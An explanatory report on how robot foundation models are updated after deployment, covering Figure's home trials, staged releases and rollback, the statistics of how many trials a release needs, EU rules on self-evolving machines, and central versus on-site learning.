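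Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, tested a model called Helix 2.5 in September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put robots to work there without any new training. Their tasks were tidying living rooms, making beds and folding towels. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour had a 9 percent success rate.

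腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test, and that any safety intervention counted as a failure. Each task used one fixed version of the model. The homes and objects were new to the robot, but it had trained on the same three tasks elsewhere.

If all 420 trials were independent, the 95 percent interval would be about 52 to 61 percent. But a dark bedroom or a slippery floor affects every trial in the same home. With 14 trials per home and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the 420 trials carry about as much information as 420 / (1 + 13 × 0.1) = 183 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 49 to 64 percent. Either way, Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, is right that a substantial gap remains before such robots are dependable in a home. The company ran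 these tests in rented houses, so they don't show how the robot would perform for a paying customer.

Amazon's account is still the most informative from a large operator, because Li and colleagues gave both the error rates and the number of picks. Reliably detecting their improvement of 0.43 percentage points takes only about 17,000 picks per method, and they had a million, so chance can't explain it. But the picks took place in test cells, not in the warehouse itself.

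None of these companies describes a robot in paid service whose weights change while it works, though they may do more than they publish. AgiBot's SOP did send new weights to working robots within about a minute, but in experiments that lasted hours.

### From a log to a new version

*Frontier Models for Every Robot* describes the same loop at many companies. Developers collect demonstrations, train a model, test it on the robot and use its failures to decide what to collect next. A robot in service also needs a safe way to put the result to work. For the picking arm, with invented figures, a full cycle could go like this:

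1. **Log.** Each arm records its images, commands and results, along with the version of its policy and the age of its suction cups.
2. **Find the gaps.** Engineers sort the failures. They discover that cardboard tubes make up 2 percent of picks but 20 percent of misses.
3. **Collect.** Operators demonstrate tube picks. A few arms also try grasps that the current policy avoids, because the ordinary log contains almost none.
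4. **Retrain.** A data centre trains a new version on old and new data together.
5. **Test.** Engineers compare the new version with the old one on tubes and on everything the arm could already do.
6. **Release in stages.** Five arms get the new version, then 50, then the rest. The others keep the old version during each stage, so both face the same day's packages.
7. **Roll back.** If misses, damage or interventions exceed a limit that the engineers set beforehand, the arms return to the old version.

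The limits have to include operator interventions, because when an operator takes over before every failure, the share of completed orders stays the same even if the policy gets worse.

To be able to roll back an update, engineers also have to store the weights, the movement scaling, the control software and any notes the robot consults as one unit. If the new version came with a wider scaling range and they restore only the old weights, every joint will move too far. The bad version's picks also stay in the log, and the next version could learn to copy them unless each pick is labelled with the version that made it.

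Retraining can hide worn parts too. *Physical AI* separately discusses how to learn from operation without concealing hardware drift. If each new version of the policy learns to press harder with a leaking suction cup, the success rate holds steady until the cup fails completely. Testing every version on a reference arm with new cups would show whether the policy or the hardware had changed.

### How many trials a release needs

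Step 5 is the expensive one. The best policy for packaging phones in *Learning from Fleet Experience* succeeded in 118 of 120 trials, or 98.3 percent. The true rate could be noticeably lower. One standard interval, Wilson's, is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.983 and n = 120, the centre is 0.968 and the margin 0.027. The interval therefore runs from about 94 to 99.5 percent, or from one failure in 17 attempts to one in more than 200. A factory would plan very differently for the two.

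Comparing two versions takes more trials. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5 percent significance level, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. If an old skill drops from 98 to 95 percent, that is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009 ≈ 585. The drop sounds small, but it means two and a half times as many failures.

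| Old skill falls from 98% to | Trials per version | Time at one minute per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | about 3,820 | 64 hours |
| 95% | 585 | 10 hours |
| 90% | about 135 | 2 hours |
| 80% | about 45 | 45 minutes |

These numbers apply to each skill separately. A robot with ten skills needs 5,850 trials of every new version, which would take one robot twelve eight-hour days. The old version's results can be reused if conditions haven't changed. Testing ten skills also makes false alarms more likely. Even if no skill has got worse, there is about a 22 percent chance that at least one will appear to have declined. A stricter threshold fixes this but requires about 990 trials per skill.

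Many published robot experiments use ten or twenty trials per task. A skill whose success rate has fallen to 80 percent will still succeed in all of ten trials about one time in nine. Experiments this small can detect the large drop in performance that follows sequential fine-tuning without replay, but not the gradual decline that would worry a robot's owner.

If engineers only want to know whether the new version is worse, they can use a one-sided test, which needs about 460 trials instead of 585. They may also need fewer trials if they start both versions from the same scenes, as Figure did when it compared policies. In the best case, where the new version fails in every scene where the old one failed and in a few more, about 260 pairs are enough. Engineers can't recreate a real scene exactly, so the reduction will usually be smaller.

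Simulation makes trials inexpensive. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) promotes simulations built from real workplaces for testing changes faster and finding failures earlier. World Labs sells this kind of technology, but this use of it is sensible. Developers can use a simulator to catch a version that has forgotten how to pick up bags before installing it on a robot arm. If a version's success depends on how a worn suction cup grips wet plastic, they can't approve it from simulation alone unless someone has modelled the cup and the water.

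A large fleet can do much of the testing through its ordinary work. At 1,000 picks an hour, one arm makes 585 picks in 35 minutes. Only one pick in 50 is a tube, so 585 tube picks take 29 hours on one arm, or about six hours on the five arms in the first stage. The real time would be longer, because tubes from one seller arrive together and their picks tend to succeed or fail together, so the test would need more of them.

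The rarer an accident has to be, the more trials engineers need to show that a new version is safe enough. After n trials without an accident, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. Showing that a robot breaks a parcel in fewer than one pick in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 picks in a row without breakage. For an injury that should happen less than once in 10 million picks, it would take about 30 million, which is too many to test before release. Speed limits, fences and emergency stops therefore have to protect against such risks whatever the policy does.

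### What EU law requires of machines that change after sale

The European Union regulates these changes through two laws. The first, the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and sets requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine. Nothing the machine learns may alter its safety functions in a way that could create a hazard.

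The regulation also requires a log of uploaded safety software versions, which must cover the five years after each upload. Data on the safety system's decisions must be kept for one year.

An independent body must assess the system if self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when a person comes near. This rule doesn't apply if an ordinary light barrier stops the arm and the learned policy only chooses where to grip. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to keep learning out of the safety system. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and it is unclear whether the term covers a network that the manufacturer trained and then froze.

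The second law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. For machinery, its strictest rules were written for AI that serves as a safety component and needs an independent assessment. Two of its provisions deal directly with continual learning:

- **Article 15(4)** concerns high-risk systems that go on learning after sale. Developers have to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A picking arm that avoids package edges, and so logs few edge grasps for the next version to learn from, carries this risk.
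- **Article 43(4)** requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes that a system makes by learning don't count as one if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation.

In practice, a provider benefits under Article 43(4) from specifying the limits of learning beforehand. A promise that the robot will "improve with experience" would be too vague to help. A plan might instead allow monthly retraining on new packaging, provided that the robot's speed and workspace stay the same and no old skill loses more than 3 percentage points. The provider would then need to run enough trials to show that any loss stays within that limit.

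The AI Act's rules for AI inside products were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on 2 August 2028. Under their deal, the Act would also no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission could write AI requirements into the machinery rules instead. Articles 15(4) and 43(4) may therefore affect robot makers mainly as a model for those requirements. A company planning a release should check the final text.

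### Central retraining or learning on site

Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, argues that robots will develop as language models did. Developers first trained those models to imitate huge amounts of text, then chose the text more carefully. The models still guessed confidently when they didn't know an answer, because imitation rewards a plausible guess. Reinforcement learning made them more reliable by scoring whole attempts. Vedder places robots somewhere in the first two stages, with far less data than language models had, and thinks it is unworkable to have people correct a robot's mistakes on every new task.

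Vedder proposes copying real scenes into a conventional physics simulator, running the reinforcement learning there, and transferring the policy back to the robot. If this works, a robot in service will mostly supply data and receive updates.

Figure's result supports the claim about pretraining. With the same task data and architecture, pretraining raised the success rate in unfamiliar homes from 9 to 56 percent. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 also matched its predecessor's success rate with half as much task data, even though the predecessor had trained on data from the place where Figure tested it. Broad pretraining can evidently replace a good deal of local data.

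The evidence for the simulation step is weaker. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, notes that Figure taught a robot to walk in simulation and transferred the skill without changes, but the approach works less well for many other tasks. Walking mostly requires a good model of the robot's own body, whereas folding a shirt or gripping a torn bag requires a good model of everything the robot touches.

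*Arcadia* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a full loop of this kind. Robots explored real rooms, a program rebuilt the rooms in simulation, and a shared model trained there. Records from deployment, including partial progress on tasks, unfamiliar objects and hardware limits, then went back into the simulator. This feedback raised navigation success on three simulated benchmarks by only 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points. Gao and colleagues say that removing any stage breaks the loop, but the system kept most of its lead over an earlier one without feedback. On a physical humanoid, it completed 46 percent of navigation trials and 27 percent of manipulation trials. Its success rates were far higher than those of its rivals, but still far too low for service.

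The argument for learning on site is that no central dataset contains certain local details, such as one building's glass doors or one arm's worn cup. LiReN's robot stopped hitting obstacles that its pretraining had not prepared it for. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* found that following demonstrations with the robot's own practice used data much more efficiently than adding demonstrations, and that the robots acquired skills well beyond the demonstrated ones. USC's *From Generalists to Specialists* likewise argues for using real-world reinforcement learning to turn general models into specialists. None of this requires separate policies, though, because a company could pool the practice data from every site and release one version.

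Testing is the bigger obstacle to separate policies. Suppose 100 robots with ten skills each retrain themselves every night. Testing the 100 new versions to the standard above would take 585,000 trials, or about 98 hours per robot. A single central version needs 5,850 trials, which the same 100 robots could finish in an hour. On-site learning would have to be dramatically better to justify the extra testing, and no published comparison shows that it is.

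A harmful update is easier to detect when a robot repeats one job very often and can recognize its own failures. A picking arm could detect within an hour or so that last night's update had made it worse at handling boxes. A home robot that folds 20 towels a day would need 29 days to make 585 attempts, and nightly updates would have changed it 29 times by then.

Central releases will probably remain the norm for the main policy, with local learning confined to parts that engineers can limit and switch off. These parts could be travel times like those in STRANDS, notes in a memory, or a small network that adjusts a frozen model. A robot that learns locally can still make local mistakes, but its owner can delete the local part and return to a tested version.
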